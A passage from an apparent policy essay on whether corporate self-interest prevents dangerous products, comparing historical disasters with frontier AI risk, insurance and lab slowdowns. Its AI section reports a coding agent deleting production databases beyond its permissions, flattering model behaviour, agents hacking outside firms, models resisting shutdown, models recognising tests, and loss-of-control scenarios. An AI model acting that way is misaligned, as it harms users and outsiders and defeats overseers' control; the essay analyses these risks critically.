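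In most of these cases someone noticed the problem and understood it, and vigilance failed when the warning reached people who didn't want to stop. But the cases are easy to overstate. Bowen and Clayton saw bad loans, which is much less than foreseeing that bad loans would bring down Lehman and AIG. The commission also looked for warnings after the crash, and some people give warnings in every boom. The home purchases that Cheng and colleagues studied suggest that the typical person in the business wasn't worried.

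Regulators had the same trouble seeing the whole danger. Snow called the mortgage regulators together in 2005 and found that each knew only part of what was happening. Around 2000, Federal Reserve governor Edward Gramlich had told Greenspan that some lenders were exploiting poor borrowers. Greenspan doubted that a crackdown would work, but he expected a Fed subcommittee to propose something if the problem was serious. When it didn't, he concluded that the problem wasn't serious.

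### The five features

| Feature | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|
| Harm bearer | Banks' shareholders, staff and some lenders; also borrowers who lost their homes, taxpayers, and workers everywhere |
| Delay | Usually one to five years from the loan to the loss, with bonuses paid in between |
| Traceability | Good for a single loan; poor for the system, because firms couldn't tell who held the losses |
| Survivability | Society survived, with very large government rescues; several major firms did not |
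| Test fidelity | Poor: ratings and risk models relied on years in which house prices rose |

The banks did better than the makers of leaded gasoline on the first three features, and also did better than Boeing on who bears the harm. This didn't save them, mainly because the losses were rare and correlated. When one restaurant fails, its competitors can learn from the mistake while they are still in business. Nearly all the banks had made the same bet, so most of them learned it was a mistake only when they took the losses themselves.

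### Was the market really tested?

Defenders of markets reply that the government had distorted the incentives long before 2008. Peter Wallison, one of the commission's four Republican appointees, wrote a separate dissent blaming federal housing policy, which had pressed Fannie, Freddie and other lenders to lend more to people with low incomes. *Wallison singles out US housing policy for causing financial crisis* (Prior, 2011) reports that he called the majority's account "a just-so story". If he is right, the crisis is weak evidence of how companies behave when they bear the full consequences of their mistakes.

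None of the other commissioners signed Wallison's dissent. The other three Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, wrote their own, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, which listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide glut of cheap credit. They pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles too, without American housing policy. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) argues that the American bubble came from a shift away from Fannie and Freddie towards privately issued bonds whose risks investors couldn't easily judge. The commission's figures fit this explanation better than Wallison's. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2 percent of those with Fannie or Freddie loans were seriously behind on their payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those whose loans had gone into private bonds.

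A broader version of the defence, that government policy distorted the market's incentives, is much stronger. Lenders expected rescues, and the Federal Reserve had kept interest rates low. International rules also let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so regulators had in effect told banks to trust the rating agencies. All of this made borrowing cheaper and risk-taking more attractive than they would have been in a free market.

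But Greenspan had expected self-interest to protect shareholders, and nobody rescued Lehman's. Bear Stearns shareholders got about $10 a share for stock that had been worth $171 fourteen months earlier. Cheap borrowing helps explain why these banks took so much risk, but it doesn't explain why Fuld still held more than 10 million Lehman shares in 2008. He seems to have kept them because he didn't see the danger.

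The defence also creates a problem for anyone who relies on self-interest elsewhere. If expecting a rescue is enough to spoil a company's incentives, those incentives work properly only when people believe the government would let the company fail. Governments find it hard to convince anyone of that when the rest of the economy depends on the company.

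## What the disasters can refute, and the successes they leave out

Any one of leaded gasoline, cigarettes, the 737 MAX and the 2008 crisis is enough to refute the claim that companies never sell dangerous products. But all four together can't refute the claim that companies usually don't, because that claim allows for exceptions.

Critics and optimists sometimes argue about different versions of the claim. Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, considers refuting an argument by analogy an insecure method and discusses how hard it is to attribute an argument to a speaker. Jensen Huang's promise "never ever" to ship unsafe products sounds like the strong version, though most optimists would probably accept the weaker one if pressed.

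### Answering a parody

The most famous parody argument is more than 900 years old. Anselm, a monk, defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of and argued that this being must exist, because it would be less great if it didn't. Another monk, Gaunilo, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Nobody believes in the island, so something must be wrong with Anselm's argument.

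Anselm's defenders reply that God and islands differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* argues that the qualities of a great island have no maximum, since someone can always imagine it with another beach. Knowledge does seem to have a maximum, because nobody can know more than everything. So "the greatest conceivable being" might make sense even if "the greatest conceivable island" doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. Alvin Plantinga and Charles Hartshorne rejected the island parody, while *In Behalf of 'In Behalf of the Fool'* (Grim, 1982) defended it.

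An optimist about AI can answer the gasoline parody in the same way, but the difference has to be relevant. It doesn't matter that a language model isn't a fuel, because the self-interest argument doesn't depend on that. Juthe (2008) explains in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that two arguments are parallel if everything that determines how well one of them works has a counterpart in the other. Leaded exhaust did its damage slowly, and nobody could trace a particular child's school results to it. If harm from AI would be quick and easy to trace, that would be a relevant difference, because the self-interest argument depends on the maker suffering for its mistakes. The five features of feedback structure are useful partly as a list of places to look for such differences.

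Even a perfect parody refutes only an argument, whose conclusion may still be true for some other reason. God could exist even though Anselm's proof fails. Similarly, AI could turn out to be safe even if self-interest and vigilance are bad reasons to expect it.

The charge of proving too much is also vague. Mizrahi points out in *On Proving Too Much* that it can mean that a premise is false, that the conclusion doesn't follow, or that the premises give it too little support. Leaded gasoline shows that a premise can be false, because poisoning the public cost the makers very little. The race to build AGI shows that the conclusion may not follow, since a firm can have reason to race even if it expects to lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. If someone claims only that companies usually hold back, the critic has to argue that "usually" is too weak to rely on.

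Govier (1985) says in *Logical Analogies* that the technique works best when the second argument is clearly parallel to the first and clearly flawed. The argument that nobody would ever sell leaded gasoline is clearly flawed, but optimists and critics disagree about whether it is parallel to the argument about AI.

### Four cases that break different premises

The disasters differ in who knew about the danger and in which parts of the optimistic argument failed, but critics often list them together as though they all proved the same point.

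| Case | Who understood the danger | What went wrong with self-interest | What went wrong with vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Outsiders without power | Poisoning the public cost the makers little | The experts who saw the danger couldn't stop the sales |
| Cigarettes | Insiders, while their companies denied it | Selling cigarettes paid better than stopping | The people who could stop the sales didn't want to |
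| 737 MAX | Some insiders, whose knowledge didn't reach the people who decided | The crashes cost Boeing far more than it had saved, but its managers didn't expect them | Warnings got lost or dismissed on the way up |
| 2008 crisis | Few people, since most insiders sincerely believed they were safe | Firms ruined themselves with bets they thought were sound | Most experts misread the risk |

An optimist who finds a relevant difference between AI and one of these cases may therefore have answered only that case. For example, AI executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas tobacco executives could choose not to smoke. That difference is a weak answer to the 2008 financial crisis, in which bankers lost their own fortunes by mistake. AI companies also discuss the dangers of their products in public, which tobacco companies didn't. But experts publicly debated the danger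 of leaded gasoline in 1925, and companies still sold it for decades.

The variety is also a problem for critics. Someone who predicts that AI companies will fail the way Boeing did can cite only one of the four disasters in this list as an example.

### How often companies get it wrong

Govier discusses an old argument by the writer Norman Podhoretz, who claimed that marijuana often leads to heroin, because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had also started with water. One flaw in Podhoretz's reasoning is that he considered only the addicts. To know how dangerous marijuana is, we also need to know how many people smoke it and never use heroin.

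Lists of industrial disasters have the same weakness. Each of the four disasters involved companies with a lot to lose and competent employees, but so did most products that turned out fine.

If these four products are among 80 comparable ones that companies have launched, the other 76 avoided disaster and the safeguards worked 95 percent of the time. If they are among only eight, the safeguards worked 50 percent of the time. There is no agreed count because people disagree about which products are comparable. Someone who counts everything large companies sell will find a tiny failure rate, but most of the successes will be harmless products such as socks. Someone who counts only new chemicals that escape into the air will find a much higher rate. Thomas Midgley alone helped develop two of the harmful ones, the lead additive in gasoline and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

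Failure rates are easier to estimate for medicines, because regulators keep records of what they approve. The physician Karen Lasser and her colleagues looked at 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1975 and 1999. Manufacturers had withdrawn 16 of them for safety reasons, or about 3 percent. Counting drugs that had acquired the FDA's most serious warning brings the total to 56, or about 10 percent. But all of these drugs had already passed compulsory trials, so the figures are little help in estimating how often unregulated companies would release unsafe products.

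Undiscovered harm makes any such count look better than it should. A researcher listing successes in 1960 might well have included leaded gasoline, which had been on the market for 37 years. Critics exaggerate the failure rate by choosing famous disasters, but their lists also leave out disasters whose causes nobody has discovered.

Even if 95 percent is the right success rate, whether it is acceptable depends on whether people survive the failures. With ordinary products, they get 76 useful inventions and four disasters they can learn from, which may be acceptable. If each of the 80 products had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.95^80, or about 1.7 percent. For a 99 percent chance of survival, each product's chance of killing everyone could be no more than about 1 in 8,000.

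An optimist can fairly object that most products, including most AI models so far, couldn't kill everyone even if they failed completely. A failure rate based on gasoline and airliners therefore isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Leaded gasoline might barely qualify as catastrophic, given how many people breathed the exhaust. But history can't supply a better estimate of extinction risk, because nobody would survive to record an extinction, so the lack of one in the record is not very reassuring.

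### Airliners, reactors, medicines and robotaxis

A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that the objection that an argument proves too much can itself prove too much, because it always relies on an analogy. If profit-seeking companies and competent engineers generally failed to prevent disasters, flying would be deadly and nuclear reactors would melt down regularly. Critics can reply that they only meant these safeguards are unreliable, but people have made flying reliably safe, and it would be useful to know how.

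Two MIT researchers calculated the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, one died for every 13.7 million, a rate about 39 times lower.

Some of the improvement in air safety came from the market. Airlines bought jets because they were fast and cheap to run, and jet engines also turned out to fail less often than piston engines. But many of the rules that made flying safer followed fatal crashes. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Regulators then made airlines install alarms that sound when a plane gets too close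 to the ground.

About six weeks before that crash, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline's crew. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses so that the whole industry could learn from them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to report their own mistakes.

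The system still fails occasionally. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 85 occasions in little more than three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there. The data had been available before the crash, but nobody had acted on it. Nobody can say exactly how much of aviation's progress came from regulation and how much from better machines, but it is hard to imagine today's safety record without the rules or the crashes that led to them.

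The American nuclear industry went further and created its own inspectors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. One plant's accident had hurt every company that owned a reactor. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

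In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year. By the 2000s that had fallen to less than once a year. Over the same period, reactors went from producing about 56 percent of their maximum output to about 90 percent. A reactor that has shut down sells no electricity, so the companies made money from many of the same improvements that made the plants safer. This example supports the optimists' case, because self-interest drove much of the improvement and the accident that prompted it caused no known deaths.

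But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO can't take all the credit. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change. The commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In his Live Science article, Akhil Bhardwaj wants AI companies to inspect one another too, but thinks this works only with public authority behind it. INPO and the commission can also both miss a problem. In 2002, workers at an Ohio plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

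Past deaths did even more to shape drug approval. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's chemist had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but had not tested its toxicity, because no law required it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress ordered companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

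That law let Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, hold up the sleeping pill thalidomide in 1960 by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. Kelsey, who had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings as a student, is one of the best examples of expert vigilance. If she had worked for the manufacturer, or had reviewed the drug before 1938, she could have asked the same questions but would have had no power to stop the sale.

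Drug trials also show how often well-informed people are wrong about their own products. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, though a team of experts thought each one was worth testing on people. Many fail because they don't work or because the company runs out of money, so the failure rate doesn't measure danger.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the success closest to frontier AI, since a trained AI system drives its cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year and found that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is an impressive result, although the company did the analysis itself. The mileage is also too low to show much about fatal crashes. American traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles,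 so ordinary drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. California reacted to near misses, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash. The state could do this because Waymo needs its permission to operate.

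Waymo deserves much of the credit for its own record, because it spent years testing with human drivers ready to take over. Regulators and past deaths probably contributed less than they did in aviation or medicine, but they still mattered. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later gave up its self-driving programme. After that and the collapse of Cruise, every company in the business knew that a bad accident could end its programme.

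In all four industries, a public authority can stop a company from operating. An optimist can cite them as evidence that self-interest and vigilance can work well alongside such an authority, but they are much weaker evidence that these safeguards would work without one.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to develop more like these industries than like a doomsday machine. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the world over decades, as companies build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. This would give people time to find and fix problems. They also think people can control AI systems through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and fail-safes.

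The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but is more worried about safety, because AI models can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even their developers. He credits the pair with pointing out that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Leaded gasoline was a normal technology in that sense, and the chaos lasted about fifty years. So calling AI normal isn't very reassuring by itself, unless AI is one of the normal technologies whose early failures are small.

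Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker can misuse a new ability at once, without waiting for companies to adopt it. But they don't think governments could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and the need for enriched uranium made those efforts easier. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society so that it can withstand attacks.

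This argument is good for hackers but weaker for loss of control, because resilience helps only if society survives the failure. It also doesn't support the self-interest argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend heavily on resilience. They complain that governments have been reluctant to do so, and warn that policymakers may otherwise be forced into harsher measures.

Breakthrough Journal is similarly sceptical of claims that AI is unprecedented, and says that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. It compares the alarming AI incidents of 2026 to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out where it fails. The comparison is helpful, but test flights mainly endanger people who agreed to take part, and the owners of the websites that escaped agents hacked had not agreed.

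*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption may be slow where safety matters most, but suggests that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If that's right, the average record of earlier technologies is a poor guide to AI, whether that record is good or bad.

### The case against analogies

Some optimists would prefer to argue without analogies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on parables instead of evidence. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome, but some of their complaints are fair. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress wouldn't make AI safe, because enslaved dragons would roast their owners once they grew up, however long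 that took. Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

They also criticise the comparison of AI training to evolution, which gave people desires that nobody could have predicted from natural selection alone. Evolution can adjust only genes, they argue, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly and so gives developers much finer control. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* similarly rejects the book's comparisons with chess. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal pieces, but a rogue AI would have to act on incomplete information and start with far fewer resources than governments have. Both replies name a relevant difference between the things compared, as Anselm's defenders did.

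The complaint about parables applies less to the four disasters, because General Motors and Boeing are real companies. Those cases are evidence about how companies and their experts behave, which matters here because companies are building frontier AI. They are not evidence of what a superintelligent machine would want, and the complaint would be fair against a critic who used them that way.

Barnett and his co-authors answer the disasters more directly. They argue that people made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, watching for problems and improving the next version, and that the same process is already working for AI. Language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. They reject the idea that people will get only one try at superintelligence, because there are many stages between an AI that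 can do nothing and one that can take over the world. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar stage.

The appeal to cars and planes is itself an analogy, and its examples are all successes. Someone who picked leaded gasoline and cigarettes instead could conclude that improvement by trial and error takes half a century. The evidence from language models is better because it is about AI. Its main weakness is that OpenAI could patch only the problems it noticed.

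S.K., in a point-by-point reply to the essay, objects that models may recognise tests or still be too weak to try anything. LeCun's faith in gradual progress faces the same objections. If they are right, the intermediate stages could pass without the failures that developers would need to learn from. S.K. also imagines a superintelligence with an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and thinks nobody should build it. Barnett and his co-authors mostly argue against the claim that doom is nearly certain. Even if they are right, the risk could still be far higher than anyone accepts from an airliner.

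*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response to the essay, takes a position between the two. It argues that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but that this doesn't make them wrong, and that trial and error will probably work. It also attributes much of the disagreement to how heavily people weigh theory against experience. That sounds right, but experience so far doesn't include an AI that could have taken over and chose not to.

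## Frontier AI: who pays for harm, and what competition does

The maker of a frontier model has a much stronger self-interested reason to prevent some kinds of harm than others. Broken code annoys the customer who paid for the model, whereas a customer who uses the model to help break into a hospital's computers gets what they wanted.

### Four kinds of harm

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the agent had broken safety rules by using an access key with too many permissions, and the founder described the incident publicly. Feedback on this kind of fault is about as good as it is for ordinary consumer products such as toasters, because the customer bore the harm,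 saw it immediately and knew its cause.

Companies can correct such faults quickly. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users absurdly, praising terrible business ideas and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted the results online, and within four days OpenAI had begun restoring the previous version.

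OpenAI's account of the episode is less reassuring. The company said its tests had looked good and people in a small trial had liked the new version, so it released the model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so their approval helped cause the flattery they later complained about, and they might never have complained if the flattery had been subtler.

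Of the four disasters, the 737 MAX is most like these visible faults, because in both cases the harm is sudden and people know whose product was involved. But most of the AI faults are far less serious than the crashes, and a company can replace a bad AI model overnight.

Other harms build up slowly across many people. A student may learn less because a chatbot does the homework, or a lonely person may come to depend on one for company. Users bear some of this harm, and outsiders, such as workers who lose their jobs, bear the rest. Nobody can easily say how much a particular student would have learned without the chatbot.

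Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* mentions accusations that chatbots have encouraged suicides and murders. Chatbots leave transcripts, which are good evidence of what they wrote, whereas leaded exhaust left no such record. But a transcript can't show whether the person would have died without the chatbot. And as more people use chatbots, researchers will have fewer non-users to compare them with, as happened with lead. Leaded gasoline is the closest match for slow harm to society, and cigarettes are the closest match for harm to users who enjoy a product that is bad for them.

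Misuse harms people the maker has never dealt with. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could trace this attack because the hackers were using its service, but victims are usually less able to trace the source. Infosecurity Magazine puts reported American losses from AI-enabled fraud at $893 million in one year, and someone who sends money to a cloned voice has little chance of learning whose model produced it.

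Even when a victim can identify the model used in a crime, its maker can blame the criminal, much as tobacco companies blamed smokers. None of the four disasters involved customers who set out to do harm. Leaded gasoline is the closest comparison, because it worked as buyers expected but harmed other people.

Loss of control would hurt outsiders first and, in the worst case, everyone, including the developers. The incidents of 2026 did little damage, but some took months to trace. In September researchers found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a software service in May, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Harm from loss of control would most resemble the 2008 crisis, because several companies are making similar bets, the bets have paid well so far, and the companies would suffer with everyone else if the bets failed.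 In 2008, however, governments could still organise a rescue, which might not be possible after the worst loss of control.

| Kind of harm | Harm bearer | Delay | Traceability | Closest disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults customers see at once | Mainly customers | Seconds to days | Good | 737 MAX |
| Slow or diffuse social harms | Users and outsiders | Months to decades | Poor, though transcripts help in single cases | Leaded gasoline; cigarettes for dependent users |
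| Misuse by others | Mostly outsiders | Minutes to months | Often good for the maker, poor for victims | Leaded gasoline |
| Loss of control | Outsiders, then possibly everyone | Hours to months so far; unknown for a capable system that hides | Good but slow so far; useless after a complete loss of control | 2008 crisis |

Self-interest therefore works best against the faults that worry people least. It also works against some harms to outsiders, if those outsiders can prove what happened. Authors who accused Anthropic of taking their books from pirate sites to train its models won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion in 2025, or about $3,000 a book. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes a lawyer who called the settlement favourable to Anthropic because it was less than 1 percent of the company's value.

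### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to describe its dangers to investors. Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 covered risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and models that develop too fast for the company to evaluate them. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the length alone proves little. But SpaceX used only 38 pages to describe its risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

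Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout used Three Mile Island to describe the same problem.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi reads the same document as playing down the danger. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling its models as an ordinary business problem. He also jokes that if AI kills everyone, the company's shares and bonds will perform identically. This weakens the self-interest argument, because an investor who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to profit from it, so share prices are a poor way to warn managers about it.

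By the end of June 2026, Anthropic could pay for smaller disasters much more easily than it could a year earlier. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout thought the company might need investors' help to cover a $20 billion liability. It now held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But Amodei has described a possible accident, in which a swarm of agents takes over the internet, that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic couldn't cover a $300 billion bill from those reserves, and it would have to raise the rest just after causing one of the worst accidents in history.

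### What insurers will cover

Trout's remedy was compulsory insurance, but there isn't much insurance for AI companies to buy. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, a four-hundredth of $20 billion. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money for the rest. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, told the Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

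Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers have also been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies released wording that excludes injuries and property damage caused by generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some specialised AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which might deny coverage for most frontier models.

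By contrast, leading insurers now state that their policies against computer crime cover attacks involving AI. The cover is often small, though. A $5 million policy might include only $500,000 for AI. These policies are also written for attacks by intruders, so they might not pay when a company's own AI agent uses a valid key to delete the company's records, as happened at PocketOS.

Insurers are nervous about AI because, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon, the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims that all came from an error by the same AI provider. Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Thousands of businesses using the same model could all have losses at once, much as many mortgages failed together in 2008.

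In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats this retreat as a problem that policymakers should fix. But the retreat also partly supports the self-interest argument, because if businesses hesitate to use a model they can't insure, its maker loses sales and has a reason to make it more predictable. Insurers who do sell AI cover often test the model first, which works as a kind of audit.

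Some people in the industry want the government to promise to cover the largest losses. That would protect victims, but it could repeat the mistake with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government could avoid some of this by charging AI companies a premium based on how dangerous their models are, if anyone could work out the right premium.

### The cost of standing still

These dangers were hard to insure, and AI companies were also taking on commitments that made slowing down expensive. Anthropic owed about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which it couldn't cancel. Zvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the equipment was running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.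 That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026.

This is less reckless than it sounds, because revenue was growing extremely fast. Almost half of that $35 billion came in the last three months. But the company charges customers mostly by usage, while much of what it owes is fixed. It told investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. The company could afford a long pause only if customers kept paying for its existing models.

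Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. OpenAI had filed paperwork for its own offering in June, and as of September it tentatively planned to go public as early as the end of the year. Going public usually makes managers worry more about the next quarter's results. The effect may be weaker at Anthropic, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters through a single special share, so impatient shareholders can't outvote them. Those shareholders can still sell, which would make it harder for the company to raise money for computing.

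Competitors were also close behind. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If that's right, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States has more room for caution than people often suppose. But that doesn't help a company worried mainly about another American company.

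A company might accept all these costs if accidents were even more expensive, but there was little sign in the summer of 2026 that they were. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had attacked outside companies. Zvi reports that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and attributes this mostly to the quality of their models. So OpenAI seems to have gained ground despite having the worse accident. Investors weren't put off Anthropic either, since its offering reportedly attracted orders for six times as many shares as were for sale.

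These are weak tests, because the accidents did little damage and many customers may have cared without switching. Giving a competitor several months is a more definite loss. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding back the model Mythos from February to June.

### The slowdown as a test

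If self-interest were enough, executives who feared a catastrophe would slow down on their own. The debate over "pacing" in the second half of 2026 comes close to testing this, because the leaders of several frontier companies said publicly that development was going too fast.

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said that AI companies might have to pace development so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

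In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two needed cooperation, and Amodei, himself an AI executive, wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom", whereas under the self-interest argument those incentives should make the companies careful.

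David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, replied that companies that want to slow down don't need anyone's approval. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he dismisses their appeals to government as requests for protection from competitors. Jensen Huang agreed that companies can choose to pace themselves.

Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down on its own. OpenAI had already paused some training, and Anthropic's founders can't be outvoted. But American competition law could treat a joint slowdown as collusion, which is why Amodei wants a waiver. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but removes only part of the danger, as Gan's model of three labs showed, so being allowed to stop doesn't make it worthwhile. If Sacks believes that companies that feared disaster would stop, he has to conclude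 that Amodei and Altman don't mean what they say.

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

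Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments with the models they already have, so they still learn much of what they would have learned by January.

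That figure measures only lost speed. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and good security work in that time could be worth far more than a three-day delay. But three days is a small sacrifice compared with the problem Amodei describes. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The waiting period has a larger effect than the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would postpone it by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models helps to build the next, so the waits accumulate. It is still well under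 a year because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Lifland's similar results come from the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent confirmation.

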